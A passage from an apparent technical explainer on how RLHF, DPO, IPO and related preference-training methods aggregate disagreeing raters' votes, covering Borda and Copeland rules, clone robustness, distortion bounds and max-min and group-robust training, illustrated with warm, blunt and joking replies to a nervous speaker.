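Suppose 100 raters now see three responses to the panicked speaker: the warm one (a), the blunt one (b) and the joke (c). Of these, 51 rank them a, b, c. The other 49 dislike being reassured and rank them b, c, a. Most raters therefore prefer a to both b and c, and everyone prefers b to c.

The warm response wins 51% of its comparisons with either alternative, so its Borda score is 0.51. The blunt response wins 49% against the warm response and 100% against c, so its score is 0.745. The table shows each method's result for these votes if the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. It uses β = 0.4 and τ = 0.1 because those settings have similar strength.

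| | Warm (a) | Blunt (b) | Joke (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank it first | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda score | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 |
| Bradley–Terry score, with a set to 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |
| Probability after RLHF or DPO, β = 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| After IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| After KTO, β = 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| After a majority vote on each pair, then IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

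The Bradley–Terry scores imply that 33% of raters prefer a to b and 69% prefer a to c, but the actual figure is 51% in both cases. The fit only has to match the average of the two percentages, and the errors cancel in that average.

KTO's result assumes equal weights and a reference point fixed at zero. When developers split comparisons into good and bad labels, the share of good labels a response receives is its Borda score. KTO therefore pushes up every response with a Borda score above one half, including both a and b here. But the net push is 0.49 on b and only 0.02 on a. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, nearly all of the probability goes to b.

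A response that beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) find it counterintuitive that RLHF can pass over such a response. In their example, three of five people rank blue as their favorite color and red second, while the other two rank red first. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule picks red.

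The Borda result is also defensible, because all 100 raters rank the blunt response first or second, while 49 rank the warm one last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. They add the standard criticism that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The 49 get their favorite here only because the other 51 rank it second. With just two responses, each one's Borda score is its share of the vote, so in the 60/40 example the Borda rule picks the response the 60 prefer.

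### Taking a majority vote first

Developers sometimes collect several votes on each pair of responses and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority votes as noise. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which is known as Copeland's rule.

In the 51/49 example, the seemingly routine cleaning leaves data showing that a beat b, a beat c and b beat c, but removes the evidence that two of those contests were nearly tied. The warm response, which the 49 raters ranked last, now comes first in place of the one they ranked first. Because every remaining label is unanimous, DPO moves all the probability to the warm response at any β, and IPO at τ = 0.1 gives it a probability of 0.96.

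Copeland's rule follows majorities more faithfully, but it discards the size of each majority.

### Voting strategically

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 51 raters who want reassurance expect the blunt response to win and falsely rank the joke above it. The blunt response then wins 49% of its comparisons with each alternative, so its Borda score falls from 0.745 to 0.49, and the warm response wins with 0.51.

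This takes coordination, since at least 48 of the 51 would have to misreport. A contractor who sees one pair at a time has little opportunity or reason to do it. The risk is greater when developers train on feedback from the public, because an organized group can submit many votes.

### Near-duplicate responses can change the winner

A response's Borda score also depends on which alternatives developers happened to include. Suppose the joke (c) is added to the earlier 60/40 split between the warm response (a) and the blunt one (b), and that 60 raters rank the responses a, b, c, 25 rank them b, a, c, and 15 rank them b, c, a. The warm response wins 60% of comparisons with the blunt one and 85% with the joke, for a Borda score of 0.725. The blunt response wins 40% of comparisons with the warm one and 100% with the joke, for a score of 0.70.

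Now suppose the dataset contains a second joke, almost identical to the first, and raters who compare the two jokes split evenly. The scores become

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{0.60 + 0.85 + 0.85}{3} \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{Borda}(b) = \frac{0.40 + 1 + 1}{3} = 0.80$$

RLHF and DPO now raise the probability of the blunt response most, although no rater has changed their mind and 60 still prefer the warm one. This is because adding the second joke gave extra weight to a comparison in which the blunt response does especially well.

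Near-duplicate responses are common because language models write them. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model asked for many answers tends to give the same few in different words. How often each appears depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, not on human preferences.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) requires that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change existing scores, and that the copy should score about the same as the original. The paper proves that standard RLHF fails this test and proposes weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Two nearly identical jokes would then share the weight of one, and the warm response would regain its lead.

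The guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly as responses change. It also requires a numerical measure of how similar two responses are, which developers would have to choose. A poor measure could treat a polite refusal and a rude one as duplicates because they share most of their words.

### What happens when another rater joins

DPO and IPO rank responses by Borda score under the conditions above, but they turn the votes into probabilities differently. Holliday and colleagues show that IPO on a fixed dataset applies a proportional version of the Borda rule. If every rater ranks all the responses and every pair counts equally, the best policy is

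$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta B(y)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\tau m n}$$

Here ∝ means "proportional to", B(y) is the number of head-to-head votes that y wins, m is the number of responses and n is the number of raters. In the 51/49 example, b wins 149 votes and a wins 102, so at τ = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds of b over a by e^(47/30), or about 4.8.

If η stays fixed, a new rater who ranks a response first can never make it less likely. Ordinary IPO doesn't fully guarantee this, because η shrinks as n grows. Suppose one rater ranks three responses a, c, b, and a second ranks them a, b, c. Adding the second rater cuts a's average lead over b from 2 places to 1.5. If the reference policy almost never produces c, this makes a less likely, even though both raters ranked it first. Holliday and colleagues describe a variant, Borda-IPO, that keeps η fixed.

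DPO can lower the probability of a response after a new rater ranks it first. This can happen at any β, even when the new rater increases that response's average lead. Holliday and colleagues give an example with three raters, whose rankings are a, c, b, then c, a, b, and c, b, a. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of a to b by 3.14. When a fourth rater ranks a first, b second and c last, the multiplier falls to 3. If the reference policy almost never gives c and splits the rest evenly, the probability of a drops from 0.759 to 0.750. This happens because the first three raters all preferred c to b, which kept b's score low. The fourth rater prefers b to c, which raises b's score more than the new votes raise a's.

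The drop in this example is tiny, but DPO can produce much larger ones. Holliday and colleagues searched the CoVal rankings, where an average of about 17 people ranked each set of four responses, using starting probabilities from three base models and β set to 0.1. In one case, adding a rater who ranked a response first cut its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. In another, adding a rater who ranked a response last raised its probability from 0.07 to over 0.99.

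Such failures are uncommon. In roughly 8–12% of the 1,320 sets of rankings for which DPO has a finite optimum, removing one rater could change the probability of the response they ranked first or last by at least one percentage point. In 14–20% of those cases, or 1.2–1.7% of all 1,320 sets, a change of that size went in the wrong direction. The large changes arise because the base models start with nearly all their probability on one response, and a β of 0.1 raises the fitted odds to the tenth power. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four responses equal starting probabilities, the failures were negligible.

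They also trained models with DPO to test whether the effect occurs in practice. They trained a separate copy on each set of rankings and reproduced 65 of the 67 failures that the formula predicted. When they trained one copy on 154 sets together, its probabilities matched the predictions less closely. Ordinary training uses far more prompts, so the frequency of failures may differ from that in the separate copies.

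DPO still has two other useful guarantees, which IPO shares. If an existing rater moves a response up their ranking, the model never becomes less likely to produce it. And if developers train on one group's rankings and then on another's, using the first trained model as the reference for the second round, the order of the groups doesn't affect the final model. Both guarantees assume that training reaches its exact optimum.

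### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda rule respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher Borda score. But this guarantee can fail when a reward model has to calculate scores from a limited set of features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, as the final layer of a reward model often does.

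*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a short account of the counterexample. Its two features can be read as length and warmth, both measured relative to a short response. Suppose 60 raters value length and warmth equally, while the other 40 care only that a response is short.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
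|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of short | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

The 60 prefer long to medium and medium to short, and the 40 prefer the reverse. Every comparison among these three splits 60/40, so the best fit puts equal gaps between their scores. Long and medium differ by one unit of length. Medium and short differ by that and by one unit of warmth, so the gaps can be equal only if warmth has a weight of zero. The model therefore rewards length alone.

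Both groups prefer the near-copy to the short response. The 60 like its extra warmth, and the 40 like that it is slightly shorter. But the reward model gives it a lower score because it is shorter. The two responses differ so little that the raters' unanimous preference hardly affects the loss, and the larger differences, on which the groups disagree, determine the weights. (The full example also includes near-copies of the long and medium responses, so that no response counts more than the others.)

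Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for scores from a small neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so it needs more responses as the degree rises.

They also show that the choice of comparisons can help. If the differences between paired responses are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space, no direction dominates the fit. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward model then agrees with raters whenever they all prefer the same response, even for pairs missing from the training data. It can still contradict the majority's ranking. Real comparisons are far from this uniform, so developers would have to select or reweight them. Ge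 and colleagues instead guarantee agreement with both unanimous preferences and the majority's ranking by replacing the usual loss with a different voting rule.

These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are frequent. The proofs also matter less for large groups of people, who rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to training on written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. A reward model could then give the higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. When there are only two or three principles, they should often all favor the same response.

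Adding features to a reward model can reduce only part of its error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates that error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as a cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a. Richer features can expose more of these cycles by separating responses that the model previously treated as the same.

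In tests on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. A richer set of features can in principle reproduce any scores that a coarser set allows, so adding features can't worsen the best achievable fit. The higher error with many features probably comes from limited data or imperfect training.

### Does one rater per comparison restore majority rule?

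In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice when its reward model violates many principles of voting theory. Part of their answer is that RLHF follows majorities if only one rater judges each comparison, as is usual in preference data.

The result is clearest when the recorded choices form a consistent ranking. If a beat both b and c, and b beat c, then a has the most wins and the fit ranks it first. The Borda and Copeland rules give the same order because there are no vote shares to average.

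But when only one rater judges each pair, the recorded winner may not be the response that most raters prefer. In the 51/49 example, suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs. The warm response, which most people prefer to either alternative, beats both only 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, of the time. The blunt response beats both of its alternatives 49% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, warm beats blunt, blunt beats the third response and the third response beats warm, so no response beats both others. If one rater judged all three pairs instead, the warm response would come first 51% of the time.

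A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If thousands of people ask for help with stage fright and a different rater judges each pair of answers, training fits one set of scores to all the votes. This pooling brings back the averaging that using one rater per comparison was supposed to avoid, so a compromise response can again score higher than the one most people prefer.

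## What can comparisons not reveal about a tradeoff between groups?

A vote for one response over another doesn't record how much the rater cares about the difference. No voting rule can recover that information, and without it developers can't tell whether a compromise between two groups is worth making.

### The same votes, two different best answers

Suppose the third response to the panicked speaker, c, is now a compromise instead of a joke. It opens with a sentence of reassurance and then gives blunt advice. Group A, the 60 raters who want warmth, rank the responses a, c, b. Group B, the 40 who want bluntness, rank them b, c, a. Say that a rater's favorite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0. The compromise is worth something in between, and the best response depends on how much:

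| Average value to the 100 raters | Warm (a) | Compromise (c) | Blunt (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone values the compromise at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| If everyone values the compromise at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The compromise is the best response in the first row and the worst in the second. The raters make the same choices in both rows, so any training loss calculated from those choices is the same in both. RLHF, DPO and IPO therefore favor the warm response in both rows because it has the highest Borda score, although it is the best response only in the second row.

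Recording each rater's group also wouldn't show whether group A values c at 0.7 or 0.3, because it shows only that the group ranks the responses a, c, b. Asking the group's raters whether they would rather have c for certain or a coin toss between a and b would distinguish the two. The toss is worth 0.5 to them, so they would take c if they value it at 0.7 and the toss if they value it at 0.3.

The averages also hold only if a favorite is worth the same to both groups. If blunt advice mattered twice as much to group B, its average value would be 0.8 and it would beat the warm response, but again nobody's choices would change.

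### Why pooled votes hide the average

Real raters waver, and wavering reveals something about strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers a will sometimes pick b. If all raters had the same preferences, the Bradley–Terry model could work back from the vote shares to the size of the gap. With a mixed population it can't, as two invented populations show:

- Everyone scores a above b by 0.41. Each person then picks a 60% of the time.
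- 68% of people score a above b by 2 points, and 32% score b above a by 6 points. The first group picks a 88% of the time and the second almost never, so a again gets 60% of the votes.

The average gap is 0.41 in favor of a in the first population and 0.56 in favor of b in the second. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so once a rater is nearly certain to choose b, a stronger preference adds almost nothing to b's vote.

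Halpern and colleagues state the general result that populations with different average values can produce identical vote shares unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in value. This holds even with one prompt and two responses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, for any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons can't even reveal which response has the higher average value.

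The error can favor a compromise or count against it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favors medium summaries, even though their average reward is 1 and the average for both long and short summaries is 1.33.

### How much value can a method lose?

A method that can't find the best response might still find a fairly good one. Distortion measures how badly it can fail:

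$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value the method achieves}}$$

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible value, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of it. In the 60/40 example, suppose the compromise's average value could be anything from 0 to 1. Always giving the warm response achieves 0.6 when as much as 1 may be possible, so its distortion is 1.67. Always giving the compromise might achieve 0. The safest policy gives the warm response 71% of the time and the compromise 29%, which limits the distortion to 1.4.

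Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for the main training methods. In their model, each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

where u is that rater's own value. The constant κ, which they write as β, measures how reliably people choose what they value more and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. At κ = 5, a rater picks the better response 99% of the time if the gap is 1 and 62% of the time if it is 0.1.

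With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

however many raters take part. This is about 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because they waver less, and wavering is the only sign of how much they care.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. At κ = 5, suppose 20% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The 20% nearly always vote for the special response, and the 80% vote for it 38% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. The special response has an average value of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but no one can tell from the votes which response is special.

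RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse than the unavoidable minimum. For large κ the bounds are:

| | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |

(Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, achieves the κ/2 minimum in both settings.)

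The exponential case requires an unusual combination of comparison data and reference policy. Take κ = 10 and three responses. Nearly everyone values a popular response at 1, a passable one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0. One person in 5,000 values only the niche response, at 1. Suppose almost every comparison includes the popular response. The passable and niche responses both lose nearly all of these, but the niche one loses slightly less often because its few supporters always prefer it. The reward model therefore scores it higher than the passable one. If the reference policy almost never gives the popular response, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from switching to it, which leaves only the other two. RLHF then picks the niche response, with an average value of 0.0002, over the passable one, with an average value of 0.1, which is a 500-fold loss.

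Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit, even at a fixed κ, when developers choose the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently.

### The case for RLHF

The 500-fold loss depends on raters judging a response that the reference policy almost never gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. They show that for a representative range of KL penalties, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion of order κB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is a bound on the difference between a response's log-probabilities in the dataset and under the reference policy. If the compared responses were sampled from the reference policy, the distortion is of order κ, which is within a constant factor of the best any method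 can guarantee.

Gölz and colleagues had left this matched case open. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail simply because users disagree, and that the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is another reason for developers to collect comparisons of their own model's responses, though doing so doesn't remove the κ/2 minimum.

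Survey data suggest that the alternatives people compare can affect the result even outside constructed worst cases. Shirali and colleagues estimated how political groups valued the answers to 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the winner for 136.

### What richer questions recover

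The κ/2 minimum applies when each rater makes one anonymous comparison. Slightly richer data can reveal much more.

A 60/40 split could mean that every rater slightly prefers a and chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b. Two comparisons from the same rater can help distinguish these cases. If raters answered the same question twice, independently each time, they would repeat their answer 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. In practice, people remember their first answer, so developers would instead link each rater's answers to different questions.

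In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what each extra answer adds. They describe a response by a list of features and a rater by a list of weights θ, and assume that the rater values a response at the sum of its features, weighted by θ. They also assume that every rater's θ has length 1, so that everyone cares the same amount overall, and that developers can ask about any direction in the feature space.

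One comparison per rater is then enough to find the response with the best average value. This is impossible under Gölz and colleagues' weaker assumptions. If q is the first response's features minus the second's, each comparison can be recorded as q when the rater picks the first response and −q when they pick the second. When the direction of q is chosen at random, a rater's record, averaged over those directions, points along their θ and has the same length for every rater. Averaging over raters therefore gives the direction of the average θ.

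One comparison from each rater can't reveal how much raters differ. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest, but a developer who cares about inequality needs to tell them apart. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each rater recover the whole distribution of preferences.

In the same model, asking raters whether their preference is strong makes a single answer as informative as two plain comparisons. In the compromise example, this would show how much group A values c. Raters who value it at 0.7 would report a weak preference for a over c and a strong one for c over b, while those who value it at 0.3 would report a strong preference for a over c and a weak one for c over b. Some developers already collect such answers, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale. But "strong" can mean different things to different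 people.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work on DPO that recommends three-way feedback when hidden groups have different preferences, because two-way labels can mix those preferences so that they can't be separated. A third option would also let raters report ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* treats ties as a possible source of recorded disagreement, separate from lasting differences between raters.

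Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, can identify preferences almost completely under suitable assumptions. Each choice compares the winner with two other responses at once, so it shows which preferences the same person holds. They add that the time a rater takes can indicate how strong a preference is, and software can record it at no extra cost. But long or difficult responses also take longer to judge, so developers would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

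Chatbots with user accounts may have information about which groups a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to train one policy that can respond differently to different groups. With one comparison per user, the policy's distortion approaches the κ/2 minimum for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. For the same accuracy, a group with 4% of users requires ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 40%.

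Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the result. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, which gives everyone the same mix. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model.

### Training on the average reward

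Shirali and colleagues ask how a direct method like DPO could aim for the average reward of several types of user. DPO misses it because it treats the average of many logistic curves as the logistic curve of an average person. The error grows with the variance V in how much users differ over a pair. A correction adds a term for it, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the first response is

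$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where h is the gap in DPO's implicit reward and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the theory recommends 1. Developers can estimate V if they know which pairs of answers came from the same person, without knowing anything else about that person. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, DPO favored responses in the middle. The corrected version favored those with the highest average reward.

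The correction is only approximate. An exact method exists if a member of every type labels every pair, and it trains only on the pairs where all of them agree. Suppose type 1 scores a above b by 2 points and type 2 scores b above a by 1. The odds that both choose a, against both choosing b, are

$$\frac{\sigma(2)\,\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(-2)\,\sigma(1)} = e^{2-1} \approx 2.7$$

The exponent is the sum of the two gaps, which equals the average gap times the number of types, and a rescaled DPO loss can learn it. But the two types agree only 32% of the time, so the method discards the other 68% of pairs. If each group always gave the same answer, as in the 60/40 example, the method would have no data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every exact loss of this direct kind must discard all the disagreements.

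They tested the exact loss with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The DPO-trained model agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when trained on anonymous labels, and on 71.7% when trained with the exact loss. For a separate reward model, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra labeling real raters would have to do to replace the discarded choices.

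Developers can use every label by training one reward model for each type of rater instead of using a single direct loss. They average the models' scores, relabel the preference pairs with the average and run ordinary DPO. This requires knowing each rater's type and storing several reward models. It also still infers how strongly each type feels from how inconsistent its choices are.

Even a perfect reward model for each group wouldn't show which group is worse off. Adding 10 to all of group B's rewards changes neither its choices nor the ranking of policies by average reward, but it makes group A look worse off under any policy. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. A rule that helps whichever group is worst off therefore needs a baseline for each group, which comparisons don't provide.

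### Choosing whom to ask

Developers with a limited budget also have to decide whose answers to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a setting in which a language model guesses people's choices from written profiles, and developers can replace only some of the guesses with real answers. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), ranks each possible question by approximately

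$$\frac{s}{M}\times w \times (U+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here, s is the expected error in the model's guess, M is the number of prompts, w is the priority that developers give the person, and U is how accurately the data already represent that person's choices. At ρ = 1, U has no influence. At ρ = −5, with the constant ε set to 0.5 as in the experiments, a person with a U of 0.8 counts 56% more than a person with the same w and a U of 0.9. WAPA estimates s by comparing the model's guesses with those of three other language models, picks the best question, updates U and repeats.

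With real answers for 20% of comparisons, WAPA raised average accuracy for a set of African profiles from 81.9% to 90.4%, while random selection reached 85.5%. Accuracy for the worst-represented tenth rose from 77.1% to 87.5%. At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people improved their accuracy by 9 to 10 points across four regional datasets, but used more than a third of the budget and left others less well represented. Doubling the weight at ρ = −5 raised the favored tenth's accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the average by at most 0.2 points.

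Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the mixed data. WAPA improved average accuracy by 75–86% as much as real answers to every question would have. Its choice of informative questions seems to matter more than its priorities. When the researchers varied the priorities on two of the datasets, no measure of the trained model's accuracy changed by more than 0.13 points for people in the training data.

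The profiles and their "real" answers were synthetic, so the results don't show how well WAPA would work with actual raters. Its welfare score also measures only how accurately the data predict each person's choices. A perfect score would show that group A ranks the responses a, c, b, but not whether the compromise is worth 0.7 or 0.3 to them.

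## Can one model be trained to balance groups by an explicit rule?

In ordinary preference training, how much one group of raters gives up for another depends on the loss function, the reference policy and β, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Some newer methods start from an explicit rule instead, such as helping the worst-off group or finding a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote.

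### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take their rule from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory. The policy should make the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\Big[\min_u\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here u runs over the groups, and $r_u$ is a reward model fitted to group u alone. Nobody has to label the groups. The software infers them from the raters' choices, and it only needs to know which choices came from the same person:

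1. The developer picks the number of groups and starts a reward model for each.
2. The software assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, then returns to step 2 until the groups settle.
4. During policy training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, makes a PPO update toward that group's rewards, and checks again.

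Suppose the 60 raters who want the warm response and the 40 who want the blunt one form two groups, and each group's reward model gives its favorite 1 and the other response 0. At β = 0.1, the max–min policy gives each response half the time, because any other mix would leave one group with an average reward below 0.5. The split doesn't depend on group size, so it would be the same if 99 people wanted warmth and one wanted bluntness. With the original groups, an average of 50 of the 100 people get the response they wanted, while a policy that always gave the warm response would satisfy 60.

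The even split depends on each reward model's zero point, and Shirali and colleagues showed that comparisons don't determine it. If all of group B's rewards were 0.2 higher, the policy would move to 60% warm. If the developer instead sets each group's average reward to zero under the reference policy, the policy stays at 20% warm, since any gain for one group is a loss for the other. The algorithm compares the groups' average rewards, but its published description doesn't explain what makes them comparable.

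### What the impossibility result shows

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about single reward models. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between what the group would get from a policy trained on its preferences alone and what it gets from ordinary RLHF on everyone's. They prove that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\, L_\pi D^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

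where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much more its preferences stand apart than those of the other groups. The first fraction contains constants that describe the reward model's features and the policy. The minimum gap is larger for a group that is small or unusual. In the 60/40 example, it is 1.5 times as large for the 40 as for the 60.

The theorem, which the paper calls an impossibility result, shows only that pooling feedback disadvantages minorities with distinctive preferences, and it doesn't establish that a different rule for a shared policy would avoid this. When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, every shared policy, including the max–min policy, falls short of what at least one of them wants.

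### How well max–min training worked

In the first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2 trained with a single reward model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. After max–min training, its reviews were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the two groups' preferences barely conflicted.

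The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the raters by following written instructions about what to prefer. Each of three tests combined two groups of 30 training raters each, and by the fourth round the software had assigned every rater to the correct group. The researchers also tested a single reward model while varying the groups' sizes. With equal groups, it correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

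The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's response over the untrained Tulu2-7B's, averaged across the three tests.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group 2 times as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, first group 6 times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
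| Single reward, first group 10 times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max–min training helped the second group without hurting the first. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting its two reward models to groups of equal size, so the closest comparison is the row for a single reward with equal groups. The second group gains about 4 points over that row, which could easily be chance with only 50 prompts per test. Much of the minority's loss in the lower rows might disappear if developers collected as much feedback from the minority as from the majority.

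The method also needs one reward model per group and a full run of PPO. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of max–min training and proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step instead.

### Minimizing the largest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO and IPO, which have no separate reward model. In their version every preference pair carries the name of the rater's group, and training minimizes the largest average loss of any group:

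$$\min_\pi \max_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the data from group g. For group-robust IPO, the squared loss replaces the logistic one. (The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm with that name.)

The software gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws a preference pair at random. If the pair comes from group g and has a loss of ℓ, the software makes the update

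$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1. It then trains the policy on the pair, multiplying the usual gradient by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. N is the number of pairs in the whole dataset, $N_g$ is the number from group g, and η is a step size. The factor N/N_g compensates a small group for turning up less often.

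Suppose both weights start at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the policy favors the warm response for everyone, with an implicit reward gap of 1. A pair from the 60 who agree has a loss of 0.31, and a pair from the 40 who don't has a loss of 1.31.

| Pair drawn from | N/N_g | Loss | That group's new weight | Gradient multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, the 60 who want warmth | 1.67 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
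| Group B, the 40 who want bluntness | 2.5 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.45 |

One vote from group B therefore raises B's weight much more than one vote from group A raises A's, and it also has more effect on the policy. If the policy had to treat everyone alike, this would continue until the two losses were equal. They are equal at a gap of zero, where both are 0.69 and the policy again matches the reference policy, giving the warm response 20% of the time. Equal loss is a strange compromise here, since it restores whatever balance the model had before training.

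But Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can treat the groups differently. It can learn to give the warm response when the prompt names group A and the blunt one when it names group B. Both losses then fall, and all 100 people can get what they want, whereas a policy that ignores the group can satisfy at most 60. The groups still compete for influence over the model's shared parameters, so the min–max rule determines whose preferences the model learns most accurately. The rule doesn't determine what the model should say when a single answer has to serve two groups that want different things, and someone still has to tell the model which group a user belongs to.

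### Results on global opinion data

Ramesh and colleagues tested group-robust IPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one.

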